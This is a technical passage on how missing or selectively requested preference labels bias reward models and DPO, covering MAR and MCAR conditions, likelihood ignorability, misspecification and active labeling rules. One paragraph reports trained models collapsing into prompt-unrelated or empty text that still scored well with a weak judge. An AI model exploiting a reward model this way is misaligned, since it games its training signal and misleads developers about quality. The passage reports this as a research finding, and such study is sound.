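| What happens to a near-tie | Answers for the better response | Learned gap (true gap 1) |
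|---|---|---|
| The person follows a slight inclination | 73% | 1.00 |
| The person picks at random | 69% | 0.80 |
| The developer drops it | 81% | 1.43 |

Keeping ties as a third answer and fitting a model that includes them avoids both errors, if the model is right. Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human data with ties to test this on. They asked two language models to mark ties in more than 160,000 human comparisons. One marked 847 and the other 3,553, so it is unclear how often people would call a tie. They also tried correcting for forced choices in the original data. Two AI judges preferred the resulting 2.8-billion-parameter model to an uncorrected one in 56% and 54% of comparisons, excluding those the judges called ties. Leaving out these ties makes the advantage look larger.

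Near-ties don't break MAR when the recorded text explains why people skip them. For example, anyone would skip a pair of almost identical responses. The problem in the calculation comes from a feeling about the pair that varies between people and occasions and isn't recorded.

### Tests with simulated annotators who skip

Researchers who train simulated robots know the true reward, so they can program artificial annotators and measure how each one affects training. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared several such annotators on two walking and two manipulation tasks, with ten runs each. One always answered correctly, one was wrong 10% of the time, one marked near-ties as equal and one skipped pairs in which both clips scored badly. The two training algorithms tested performed fairly well with the skipping and tie-marking annotators, but often did poorly when an annotator gave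 wrong answers. On a difficult four-legged walking task, skipping and marking ties produced better results than perfect answers.

This is weak evidence that skipping is safe. The simulated annotator decided whether to skip based on the total rewards of the two clips, regardless of which clip was better. Both clips were recorded, so the labels were MAR by construction. The benchmark did not include an annotator who answers more often when a particular side wins.

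*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated annotators who skip a pair when the two clips' total rewards are close, so skipping again depends only on the recorded clips. When the system requested labels for the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, the annotators could tell the clips apart in only 13–32% of cases, depending on the task. The paper's own method, which looks for pairs that are easy to distinguish, raised this to 47–76%. A rule that selects uncertain comparisons may therefore also select the ones people skip.

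Real people showed a milder version of the pattern. Given clips of a simulated walker, they answered 53% of the disagreement-based requests and 63% of the others. Their answers matched the true reward 67% of the time on the disagreement-based requests and 87% on the others, so the labels on the harder pairs were also noisier. In a further experiment by Mu and colleagues, people answered more often and made fewer mistakes as the difference in reward grew.

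Labeling hard pairs is sometimes better than avoiding them. In Lee and colleagues' tests, choosing uncertain pairs produced more ties than other methods, but the resulting robots performed better. The ties were kept in the training data and counted as half a vote for each side. *S-EPOA* (2024) simulates the remaining case, in which an annotator labels near-ties at random (the second row of the table above).

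### Requests that nobody answers

A request can also fail because the person never responds. MAR is plausible if the developer has the same information about people who respond and people who don't, such as their language, device, past response rate and whether the request reached their screen, and if this information explains who responds. It fails if people leave because of the output itself. A user who gets a useless answer may close the app before the question about quality appears, and the log will show a missing response, just as it would for a satisfied user who was in a hurry.

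Even non-response that is MAR can damage a system that chooses its own requests. Robinson and colleagues simulated this on four artificial datasets. A model requested labels for ten items in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers repeated every simulation 200 times. Overall, 30% of possible requests would get an answer. In the MCAR version, every item had the same chance of an answer, and the models improved, though often more slowly than with full response. In the MAR version, the chance was 0.1% in one region of the data and high elsewhere, and the models stalled or got worse.

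The cause is a feedback loop. The model is unsure about a region because it gets almost no labels from it, so it sends more requests there, and almost all of them go unanswered. Positivity technically holds, since the 0.1% response rate there is above zero, but the developer would need about 1,000 requests for each label. When the researchers raised the response rate in the difficult region while keeping the overall rate at 30%, the gap between the MAR and MCAR versions closed.

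Their correction multiplies how useful a label is expected to be by the estimated probability of getting it, using an optimistic estimate where that probability is uncertain. When combined with a method that requests labels for items on which several models disagree, the correction clearly helped on three of the four datasets. It made results worse on the fourth, because the region where requests were likely to be answered was unlike the rest of the data, and a model that learned mainly from that region drew the wrong boundary elsewhere. In a more extreme illustration on the same dataset, requests in the unresponsive region were never answered, and the learned boundary was reversed.

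Robinson and colleagues also tested the correction on records from 1.1 million users of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The task was to predict whether someone who clicks on a product will buy it, so a label existed only if the user clicked. The correction improved the model's AUROC by up to 10%, with smaller gains when the estimates of who would click were poor. Leaving unanswered items in the pool so that the system could request their labels again made almost no difference. The study deliberately left out MNAR non-response, so its results don't show whether the correction works for users who stay silent because of what they think of the output.

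### Copies, clicks and ratings

People who rate an answer unprompted tend to have strong feelings about it. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, treats this as one of two basic problems with learning from user feedback, along with mistaken clicks. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up while 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The developer receives 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, so only 44% of the ratings are positive even though 80% of users are satisfied.

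Comparisons over time can still be useful if the two click rates stay the same. A new version that satisfied 90% of users would get 64% positive ratings, so the developer would see that it had improved, but not by how much. But a redesign that makes complaining easier would make the same model look worse. The log should therefore record which version of the buttons each user saw, whether the user scrolled to the end of the answer, and how often that user normally clicks. Together with the type of task, these facts could make MAR plausible among users who differ mainly in their habits, but they cannot do so when clicking depends on satisfaction itself.

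Copying an answer is an even more selective signal because it has no opposite action, so $b$ is zero in the odds formula and every recorded label is positive. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with each kind of answer, and satisfied users copy 50% of the factual answers and 5% of the chat replies. The copy rates are then 30% and 3%, and a reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad will learn that factual answers are ten times as likely to be good.

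The ImplicitRM method trains one estimator for whether the user liked the answer and another for whether the user would act, then multiplies their outputs to predict copying. It was tested by hiding labels in three existing datasets and measuring $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
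| Treat uncopied as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Same, with inverse-probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Weighting barely helped because it still counted satisfied users who copied nothing as dissatisfied. ImplicitRM's advantage on UltraFeedback was largest, at about 0.65, when only 10% of satisfied users acted, and fell to about 0.10 when 90% did.

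These results call for caution for two reasons. First, whether users acted in the simulation depended on their preference and not on the kind of prompt, so the simulation did not reproduce the contrast between factual answers and conversation that motivates the method. Second, the two estimators play interchangeable roles in the training objective, so a developer cannot tell from copy data alone which one measures preference. A copy rate of 20% could mean that 40% of users are satisfied and half of those copy, or that 80% are satisfied and a quarter of those copy. The developer would need outside information to tell these cases apart, such as direct answers from a random sample of users.

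### Answers without a stable preference

These calculations all assume that a missing label has a definite value, the one a person would have given. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption often fails for judgements about values. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, which found that people answer questions they have no opinion on and often give a different answer when asked again months later. They distinguish these "non-attitudes" from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

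When the same person rated two similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

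It is harder to say how many of these people had no real preference. The PluriHarms comparison covers only seven pairs of prompts, some of which differ in meaning. In PRISM, the paper classified 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content as non-attitudes, based on whether the content seemed to give any basis for a preference. But it had picked those 44 because they were inconsistent. Careless reading could explain some cases, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. Critics of their position argue that a reward model with suitable noise terms could account for such variation, or that the variation averages out over many labels.

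Averaging does not solve the problem if inconsistent annotators' ratings are skewed in one direction, as they were in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But this removal is also a form of selection related to the label, because it mostly removes lenient ratings. Consistent annotators may be more careful, or they may rate everything as harmful. The paper leaves open whether filtering improves the reward model. Recording more about the annotators may not help much, since demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

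How instability affects missing-data methods depends on its kind. If someone would choose A on 75% of occasions, the missing label is a random draw, not a fixed fact about that person. MAR still makes sense in this case. It requires that, given the record, skipping does not depend on how the draw would have come out. The developer has to specify the wording and the conditions of the draw, because changing them may change the 75%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference of this kind can be defensible.

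If someone has no preference, no label is missing. In the earlier example, annotators skipped 300 of 1,000 comparisons, and the correct figure for A was 50% because 250 of those 300 would have gone to B. If all 300 had instead been skipped because the annotators had no preference, the correct figure among people who had one would be 64%, and correcting it to 50% would introduce an error. The 700 answers are the same in both cases, so developers cannot tell the cases apart if the interface offers only A, B and "skip". Developers who want to distinguish them should let people choose "no preference", "cannot judge" and "prefer not to answer" separately, and should show some comparisons to the same person twice.

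## When a reward model can be trained on requested labels without correction

If a request rule uses only recorded information and people answer every request, the labels are missing at random (MAR). The simplest approach is then to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss over the labelled pairs, ignoring how they were selected. Rubin's 1976 result gives the conditions on the selection process under which this is valid. The result also assumes that the reward model's form is correct, which is harder to guarantee because the developer controls the request rule but not people's preferences.

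### How the request term drops out

Let $\theta$ be the reward model's parameters and $p_\theta(Y_i \mid X_i)$ the probability the model gives to label $Y_i$. Let $g_\psi(R \mid X,U,Y)$ be the probability that exactly this pattern of present and missing labels arises, where $\psi$ stands for anything unknown about how labels go missing. The probability of all the labels together with the pattern is

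$$P(Y,R \mid X,U) = \prod_i p_\theta(Y_i \mid X_i) \times g_\psi(R \mid X,U,Y).$$

The developer has only some of the labels. The likelihood of what the developer does have is the sum of this expression over every value the missing labels could take:

$$L(\theta,\psi) = \sum_{Y_{\text{mis}}} \Big[\prod_i p_\theta(Y_i \mid X_i)\Big]\, g_\psi(R \mid X,U,Y).$$

Under MAR, $g_\psi$ has the same value whatever the missing labels are, so it comes outside the sum. Each unlabelled pair then contributes $p_\theta(0 \mid X_i) + p_\theta(1 \mid X_i)$, which is 1. This leaves

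$$L(\theta,\psi) = g_\psi(R \mid X,U,Y_{\text{obs}}) \times \prod_{i:\,R_i=1} p_\theta(Y_i \mid X_i).$$

Only the second factor contains $\theta$, and its negative logarithm is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over the labelled pairs. The $\theta$ that minimises this loss therefore maximises the full likelihood, provided $\theta$ and $\psi$ are distinct, meaning any value of one can occur with any value of the other.

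For example, we can treat the violation rate of the unsure group in the example pool as an unknown $\theta$. With a request probability of 0.8, the group's 200 outputs give on average 64 violations, 96 harmless outputs and 40 blanks. The probability of a blank is $0.2\theta + 0.2(1-\theta) = 0.2$ for every $\theta$, so the blanks carry no information about $\theta$, and the likelihood peaks at $\theta = 64/160$, or 40%.

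If reviewers skip half of the violations they receive, which earlier made the rate look like 25%, a blank has probability $0.6\theta + 0.2(1-\theta) = 0.2 + 0.4\theta$, which rises with the violation rate. With 32 violations, 96 harmless outputs and 72 blanks, the full likelihood, $\theta^{32}(1-\theta)^{96}(0.2+0.4\theta)^{72}$, peaks at exactly 40%, but an analyst needs to know how often reviewers skip violations to write the last factor.

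Distinctness matters less than MAR. Suppose a labelling company already knows how people's preferences split on each pair and sends out only the pairs with a nearly even split. Sending a pair is then evidence that its split is nearly even, so the pattern of requests carries information about $\theta$. The labels are still MAR, and a developer who ignores the pattern loses that information without biasing the fit. Galati (2019), in *A fresh look at igorability for likelihood inference*, argues that distinctness is the analyst's choice about whether to impose a relationship between the two sets of parameters.

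### Rules that use the current reward model

Picking pairs by the current reward model's uncertainty does not in itself violate distinctness, because the requests depend on $\hat\theta$, an estimate computed from labels that people have already given. The $\theta$ in the likelihood, by contrast, is a candidate value of the true parameters. Suppose the current model gives the first response in a pair a 55% chance of winning, and the rule therefore requests a label with probability 0.9. That probability is 0.9 whether the candidate $\theta$ implies a true chance of 30% or 80%.

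The same holds over many rounds. If $h_{t-1}$ is everything on record before round $t$, $R_t$ is the pattern of requests in that round and $S_t$ is the set of pairs labelled in it, then

$$L(\theta) = \prod_t \Big[\, g(R_t \mid h_{t-1}) \prod_{i \in S_t} p_\theta(Y_i \mid X_i) \Big].$$

Every $g$ is a number the developer could compute from the log, and none of them depends on $\theta$. When code makes the requests and uses only what is in the log, there is no unknown $\psi$.

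### Realised and everywhere MAR

The derivation assumed MAR only for the pattern of requests that actually occurred, a weaker condition that Seaman and colleagues call realised MAR. This is enough for comparing how well two settings of $\theta$ explain the observed labels, and for a Bayesian analysis if the prior treats $\theta$ and $\psi$ as independent. Standard errors, confidence intervals and significance tests describe what would happen over repeated runs, so they need everywhere MAR, which covers every pattern and every set of labels that could have occurred.

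Suppose a company's lawyers delete any label that records a serious violation, but one batch has no such labels to delete. Nothing is missing from that batch, so it is realised MAR and its likelihood is correct. Over many batches, however, the estimated violation rate would be too low on average, and 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. The statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle disagreed in print over a complete dataset of this kind. Seaman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different definitions, as Heitjan was using realised MAR and Diggle was using everywhere MAR.

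A request rule written in code satisfies everywhere MAR, but standard errors should still be computed from the observed information, which is the curvature of the loss on the labels actually obtained. The expected information averages over datasets the model might have produced, and computing it as if there had been no selection is safe only under MCAR.

Ignorability in this sense also applies only to likelihood-based methods. A raw average of the labels, such as the example pool's 33%, is valid only if labels are missing completely at random (MCAR).

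MAR is sufficient for ignoring the request process, but not always necessary. Suppose one reviewer labels every output and a second reviewer agrees with that label 90% of the time, regardless of the output. The second set of labels adds no information about the violation rate, so it does not matter which of them are missing or why. *Missing at Random, Likelihood Ignorability and Model Completeness* (Lu and Copas, 2004) gives a version of this example with normally distributed data. It also proves that such exceptions disappear when the model for the data is "complete", a technical condition on how varied its distributions are. A model that can give each output any probability of being a violation meets this condition. A developer with a flexible judge and one label per output therefore cannot assume that label-dependent skipping is harmless.

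### What the model has to represent

Rubin said the conditions lead to "correct inferences". Galati points out that this means only that the analyst is using the correct likelihood for the chosen model, not that the model suits the data. The trained reward model will match people's preferences only if two further conditions hold.

The first is that some setting of $\theta$ gives the true preference probability for every pair. The second is that the model's inputs include everything that influenced the request and also bears on the label. We assumed this in the first equation above by writing $p_\theta(Y_i \mid X_i)$ without $U$. This assumption fails when the request rule uses a user profile that the reward model never receives, as in the earlier example of beginners and experts.

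When both hold, training can still work with a hard threshold, even though the threshold violates positivity. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score, so if people compare A with B and B with C, the two fitted gaps add up to a prediction for A and C. This requires a chain of labeled comparisons connecting the responses. Suppose a prompt has two good responses and two bad ones, and the current model is so sure that either good one beats either bad one that the rule never requests those comparisons. In a model with a separate score for each response, adding 5 points to both good responses leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels don't determine the gap between the groups. A neural network would set that gap from what it had learned on other prompts.

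In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify this connectivity as one of two factors that determine how many labels training needs. The other is the margin, or how decisively people prefer one response to the other, and larger margins are easier to learn from. A rule that requests labels only for close calls can therefore do badly on both. They also prove that if a Bradley-Terry model can represent the preferences in a dataset, minimising the loss recovers them for the pairs that the dataset compares. The theorem concerns preferences among labelled comparisons. Under MAR, these are the same as preferences in the whole pool.

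### Fitting a model that cannot match the preferences

If no setting of $\theta$ is right for every pair, the training loss has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others. Let $w_j$ be the share of labels that go to pair $j$, $p^*_j$ the true preference probability and $p_{\theta,j}$ the model's. With plenty of labels, the average loss is

$$\text{constant} + \sum_j w_j\, D(p^*_j \,\|\, p_{\theta,j}), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

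$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures mismatch and is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. If some $\theta$ makes every $D$ zero, that $\theta$ minimises the sum whatever the shares are. Otherwise, the minimising $\theta$ depends on the shares. Each pair's share is proportional to its frequency in the pool times its request probability, so in this case the request rule affects what the reward model learns. Pukdee and colleagues prove this decomposition for reward models and describe the fitted model as a projection of the true preferences onto the nearest preferences the model can express.

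*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves the same for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's implied score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after training and its probability before.

Their example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The language model has a single parameter and gives the responses in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. With DPO's constant set to 1, the implied scores are $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0. Response 3 is always halfway between the other two, when it should be below both. Each pair pulls $\theta$ towards a different value:

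- The true gap between responses 1 and 3 is 1, which requires $\theta = 1$.
- The true gap between responses 2 and 3 is 2, which requires $\theta = -2$.
- Response 1 is truly 1 point below response 2, which requires $2\theta = -1$, or $\theta = -0.5$.

If 50 of the 60 comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, that pair dominates the fit, and the fitted value is $\theta = 0.40$. With ten comparisons of each pair, the fitted value is $-0.43$.

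| Comparisons (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.895 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |

With the unbalanced counts, training makes the best response the least likely and leaves the model worse than before. A request rule could easily produce such counts. If each pair came up 50 times and the rule requested labels with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 1, the developer would expect 5, 5 and 50 labels. They would all be MAR, and the labelers could follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A thousand times as many labels in the same proportions would give the same $\theta$.

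For $\theta$ to change sign, responses 1 and 3 must be compared about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. Requests based on the model's own uncertainty would not produce this imbalance from the balanced fit, because that model is most uncertain about the two pairs that include response 3, and the rule would request more of both. With counts of 5, 50 and 50, $\theta$ is about $-0.33$ and the average reward is 1.13, so the gain is smaller but response 2 still ranks first.

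The failure comes from the restricted form of the model. A separate reward model limited to scores of $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0 would fail in the same way, but one with a free score for each response would learn the rewards correctly from any of these counts. Gopalan and colleagues also note that if the reward model is accurate, ordinary reinforcement learning against it raises the average reward even when the language model is limited. This is a reason to prefer a large, separate reward model when the request rule is very uneven.

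It is less clear how much of this carries over to real language models. Gopalan and colleagues propose a method called AuxDPO, which gives each training response an adjustable offset to account for what the model cannot express. The offsets are limited to changes that would not alter the best policy available to the model. On the unbalanced counts, AuxDPO reached an average reward of 1.199. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for preference judgements. Accuracy rose by 14% over the starting model with DPO and by 32% with AuxDPO. In further tests, AuxDPO had a clear advantage when only a small part of the network was trainable, which is expected if a limited model is the problem. But none of these tests varied how often pairs were compared, so they do not measure how much harm a request rule can do.

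### Preferences that no single score can represent

A bigger network does not remove every kind of misspecification. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each response a single score, and human preferences may not fit any set of scores.

One reason is that annotators have different preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that even if each group of annotators follows the Bradley-Terry model, their pooled preferences do not in general follow it. In the paper's example, half of the annotators give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Response 2 has the highest average reward, at 5, compared with 4.5 for response 1 and 4 for response 3. If the first two responses appear equally often in the data, DPO prefers response 2 when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses. When the third makes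 up 4%, DPO prefers response 1, even with unlimited data.

The change happens because DPO ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. Response 1 beats response 3 in 57% of comparisons and response 2 does so in only 52%, so adding comparisons with response 3 favours response 1. The example is less dramatic than it looks, because response 1 wins 49.8% of its direct comparisons with response 2 and a small change can reverse the order. Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal using a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans whether they would consider buying an electric car. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as the alternative changed which answer ranked first. However, they had to model the comparisons from the survey answers, because nobody had actually compared two responses.

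Another reason is that some differences are harder to notice than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log odds of a preference as $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that a careful person would find, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favouring the first answer. The fitted scores are a rescaled version of the true rewards if $\beta$ is the same for every pair and $\eta$ is zero, but they can rank answers in the wrong order if $\beta$ varies.

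Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B and easy to miss next to A. Most people prefer the better response in every pair, but with equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0, which ranks B above A.

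Balanced counts caused the reversal here but prevented it in the example of Gopalan and colleagues. If A and B are compared more than about 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs, A ranks first again in the fitted model. An uncertainty-based rule would request more comparisons of A and B, because they have the closest fitted scores. So no mix of comparisons is safe for every misspecified model, and a request rule can correct a ranking as well as distort one. A developer can decide which mix of comparisons the reward model should be most accurate on, and check whether the labels reflect that mix.

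Xing also separates comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", where one response has a serious flaw that few people notice. Both produce labels near 50:50, so a rule that selects uncertain comparisons will include both, and the Bradley-Terry model will treat both as near-ties. When attention is low, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows as $1/(\beta^2\Delta^2)$, so halving attention quadruples it. Giving reviewers more time or better tools may then help more than requesting more labels.

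Real votes provide some evidence of such misfit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A must sum to zero. Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and found departures larger than sampling noise would explain. Differences between voters could produce the same pattern, so the test does not show that attention is the cause.

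A reward model can also fit its training comparisons well without measuring what people prefer. Pukdee and colleagues show that if a developer builds comparisons by drawing the "preferred" answer from one generator and the "rejected" answer independently from another, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. The score it learns for an answer is the logarithm of the first generator's probability of producing that answer divided by the second's. If the first generator uses bullet points in 60% of its answers and the second in 20%, and they otherwise write alike, an answer with bullet points will score 1.79 points higher than one without, regardless of whether people prefer bullet points.

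### Whether to ignore request probabilities that are known

The factorisation removes the request probabilities from the likelihood even though the developer knows them exactly. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to discard them. In 1992, David MacKay defended doing so by appealing to the likelihood principle, which holds that conclusions should depend on the data received and not on other data that someone might have collected. On this view, a Bayesian who actively chooses which data to collect has no selection bias to correct for, as long as the analysis uses all the data gathered.

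James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published a counterexample in 1997 for problems with far more unknowns than labels. A simplified version has 10,000 outputs, each with its own unknown probability of being a violation, and the label on one output gives no information about any other. The rule requests labels with probability 0.9 for half of the outputs and 0.1 for the other half. Unknown to the developer, all the outputs in the first half are violations and all those in the second half are harmless. The true violation rate is 50%, but the developer receives labels for about 4,500 violations and 500 harmless outputs, so about 90% of the labeled outputs are violations.

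A Bayesian who ignores the request probabilities and gives every output the same prior, centred on an unknown common average, will estimate from the labels that this average is about 90%. The Bayesian then assumes that the 5,000 unlabelled outputs are similar and reports a violation rate of about 90%. Dividing the labelled counts by the request probabilities instead gives 4,500/0.9 = 5,000 violations and 500/0.1 = 5,000 harmless outputs, which is the correct rate of 50%.

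A larger pool would not help the Bayesian, because each new output adds another unknown. Without the request probabilities, even a careful analyst could not rule out the 90% estimate. A second developer could have outputs that really are violations 90% of the time and request every label with probability 0.5. The two datasets would then look alike, with half the outputs labelled and 90% of the labels recording violations. A method that ignores the request probabilities must give both developers the same answer, which will be badly wrong for at least one of them, even though the labels are MAR in both cases.

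Linero (2021), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, explains what goes wrong in Bayesian terms. Define the selection bias as the average label among labelled outputs minus the average over the whole pool. It equals

$$\frac{\text{Cov}\big(P(Y=1 \mid X),\ \pi(X)\big)}{E[\pi(X)]},$$

where $\pi(X)$ is the request probability. In the example pool this is 0.042/0.2, or 21 percentage points, the difference between 33% and 12%. Ignorability requires the prior to treat the labels and the requests as unrelated. When there are many input features, two unrelated functions of them are almost certain to be nearly uncorrelated. So a prior that seems to say nothing about selection bias in fact says, with great confidence, that there is almost none.

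For the linear models with many small effects that Linero analyses, the prior standard deviation of the selection bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of features. Recording 100 times as many features makes it 10 times smaller, which concentrates the prior more tightly around zero. This is hard to defend as a belief, because the selection bias depends on the labels and the requests, and measuring more features does not change it.

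The data may not overcome such a prior. Linero ran simulations with 200 cases and 1,000 features on the related problem of estimating a treatment's effect when the treatment was not assigned at random. With moderate selection bias, 95% intervals from the standard prior contained the true effect 12% of the time, and with strong bias they never did. Intervals from a corrected prior contained it 95–96% of the time. When there was no selection bias, the corrected prior had a larger typical error than the standard prior, 0.11 compared with 0.08.

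The corrected prior lets the outcome depend on the selection, which is also the main Bayesian reply to Robins and Ritov. The analyst adds a function of the request probability to the model as an extra input. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the model could then learn separate violation rates for outputs with request probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and its overall estimate would be 50%. The request probabilities enter through the prior, as information about which outputs are likely to be violations. They still do not appear in the likelihood, so the analysis obeys the likelihood principle. Such a dependence is natural to assume when requests are based on a model's uncertainty, because the rule selects outputs for a reason related to their probable labels.

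Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, grants that Bayesian methods can match the best alternatives in such problems, but argues that this does not save the Bayesian position, because their priors come from working backwards from those alternatives and do not express anyone's beliefs. One sign is that the prior may have to change with the question, even when the data and the prior knowledge stay the same. He adds that anyone whose prior treats thousands of unknowns as similar and unrelated must expect nearly the same average in any large subset of them, which is why the Bayesian above expected unlabelled outputs to be like labelled ones. Linero uses similar mathematics to reach almost the opposite conclusion, that anyone who takes selection bias seriously already has a Bayesian reason to use the request probabilities.

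Both sides would keep the request probabilities and use them, so their disagreement matters less to a developer than their philosophies suggest. The counterexample also concerns an average over the pool, whereas a reward model has to score individual responses. Reward models are useful because similar texts tend to get similar judgements. If one output's label gave no information about another's, no method could score an unlabelled response, even with the request probabilities. Linero finds that the standard prior does less harm when features are strongly correlated, as those from a pretrained language model may well be. But that analysis covers regression models, and even in the favourable cases Linero found little to gain from leaving out the correction.

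## Choosing a request rule

A developer can use request probabilities in a correction only if someone recorded them and none is zero. The choice of request rule determines both before labeling begins. The simplest rule, a random draw with the same probability for every output, needs no correction. Selecting by uncertainty loses that advantage. It is meant to produce a better model from the same number of labels, but experiments have had mixed results on whether it does.

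### Comparisons with random selection

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters by online DPO. At each step the model writes several new responses to each prompt, a judge picks the better response in some of the pairs, and the model trains on those picks. They chose the pairs either at random or by an active rule, which selected the prompts with the least predictable responses and, within those prompts, the pairs with the largest difference in implied score.

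The table gives averages over three runs on harmlessness prompts. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The last two columns show the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1% | +1.2% |
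| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5% | +0.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3% | +0.8% |
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5% | −0.9% |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3% | −2.1% |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4% | −0.4% |

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had the higher win rate for every model, but active selection did slightly better on the benchmarks. With Skywork, a strong open reward model, the two rules' win rates were within 5 points. One cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with the random one.

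DeBERTa is a much weaker reward model, and some of the random runs that used it collapsed. A collapsed model writes text that is unrelated to the prompt but still scores well. In one collapse under another judge, Gemma-2B eventually produced only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%. Active selection avoided most of the damage. Oh and colleagues say this benefit is clearest for Gemma-2B, but their figures for Llama-3.2-3B under DeBERTa show nearly the same loss. Each setting had three runs, so a single collapse can produce averages like these.

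The study is weaker evidence against uncertainty-based requests than its title suggests. The second step of its active rule picks the pairs with the largest score gap, where the model is most confident about the preference, so the study did not test a rule that requests the least certain comparisons. The twentyfold computing time is also only about three minutes per cycle, which matters when a model supplies the labels but much less when people take hours to do so.

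Melikidze and colleagues tested such a rule. For each prompt, 30 language models each wrote a response, the rule chose two of them, and a language model judged the pair. They then used the labelled pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
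|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted gap, by random sampling (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning. For the reward model, it was 0.019 better, just under the 0.02 the researchers treat as significant. The two rules that clearly beat random choice on both tasks use uncertainty estimates, but they select pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other.

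The reduction in labels also depended on the task. For fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these two rules worked better than 60,000 random ones. A reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on a full dataset collected without active selection, which is roughly a third fewer.

### What a rule counts as uncertain

"Uncertainty" can refer to several quantities, which can lead to different label requests. Suppose a reward model has estimated the score gap between the two responses in each of three pairs, and each estimate has a margin of error.

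| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Plausible range | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

A rule based on the largest margin of error selects pair A, although the better response is already clear. A rule that favors predictions near 50:50 selects pair C, where the gap is known to be tiny. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) subtracts the estimated gap from the margin of error, so its rule selects pair B, where the sign of the gap is least certain.

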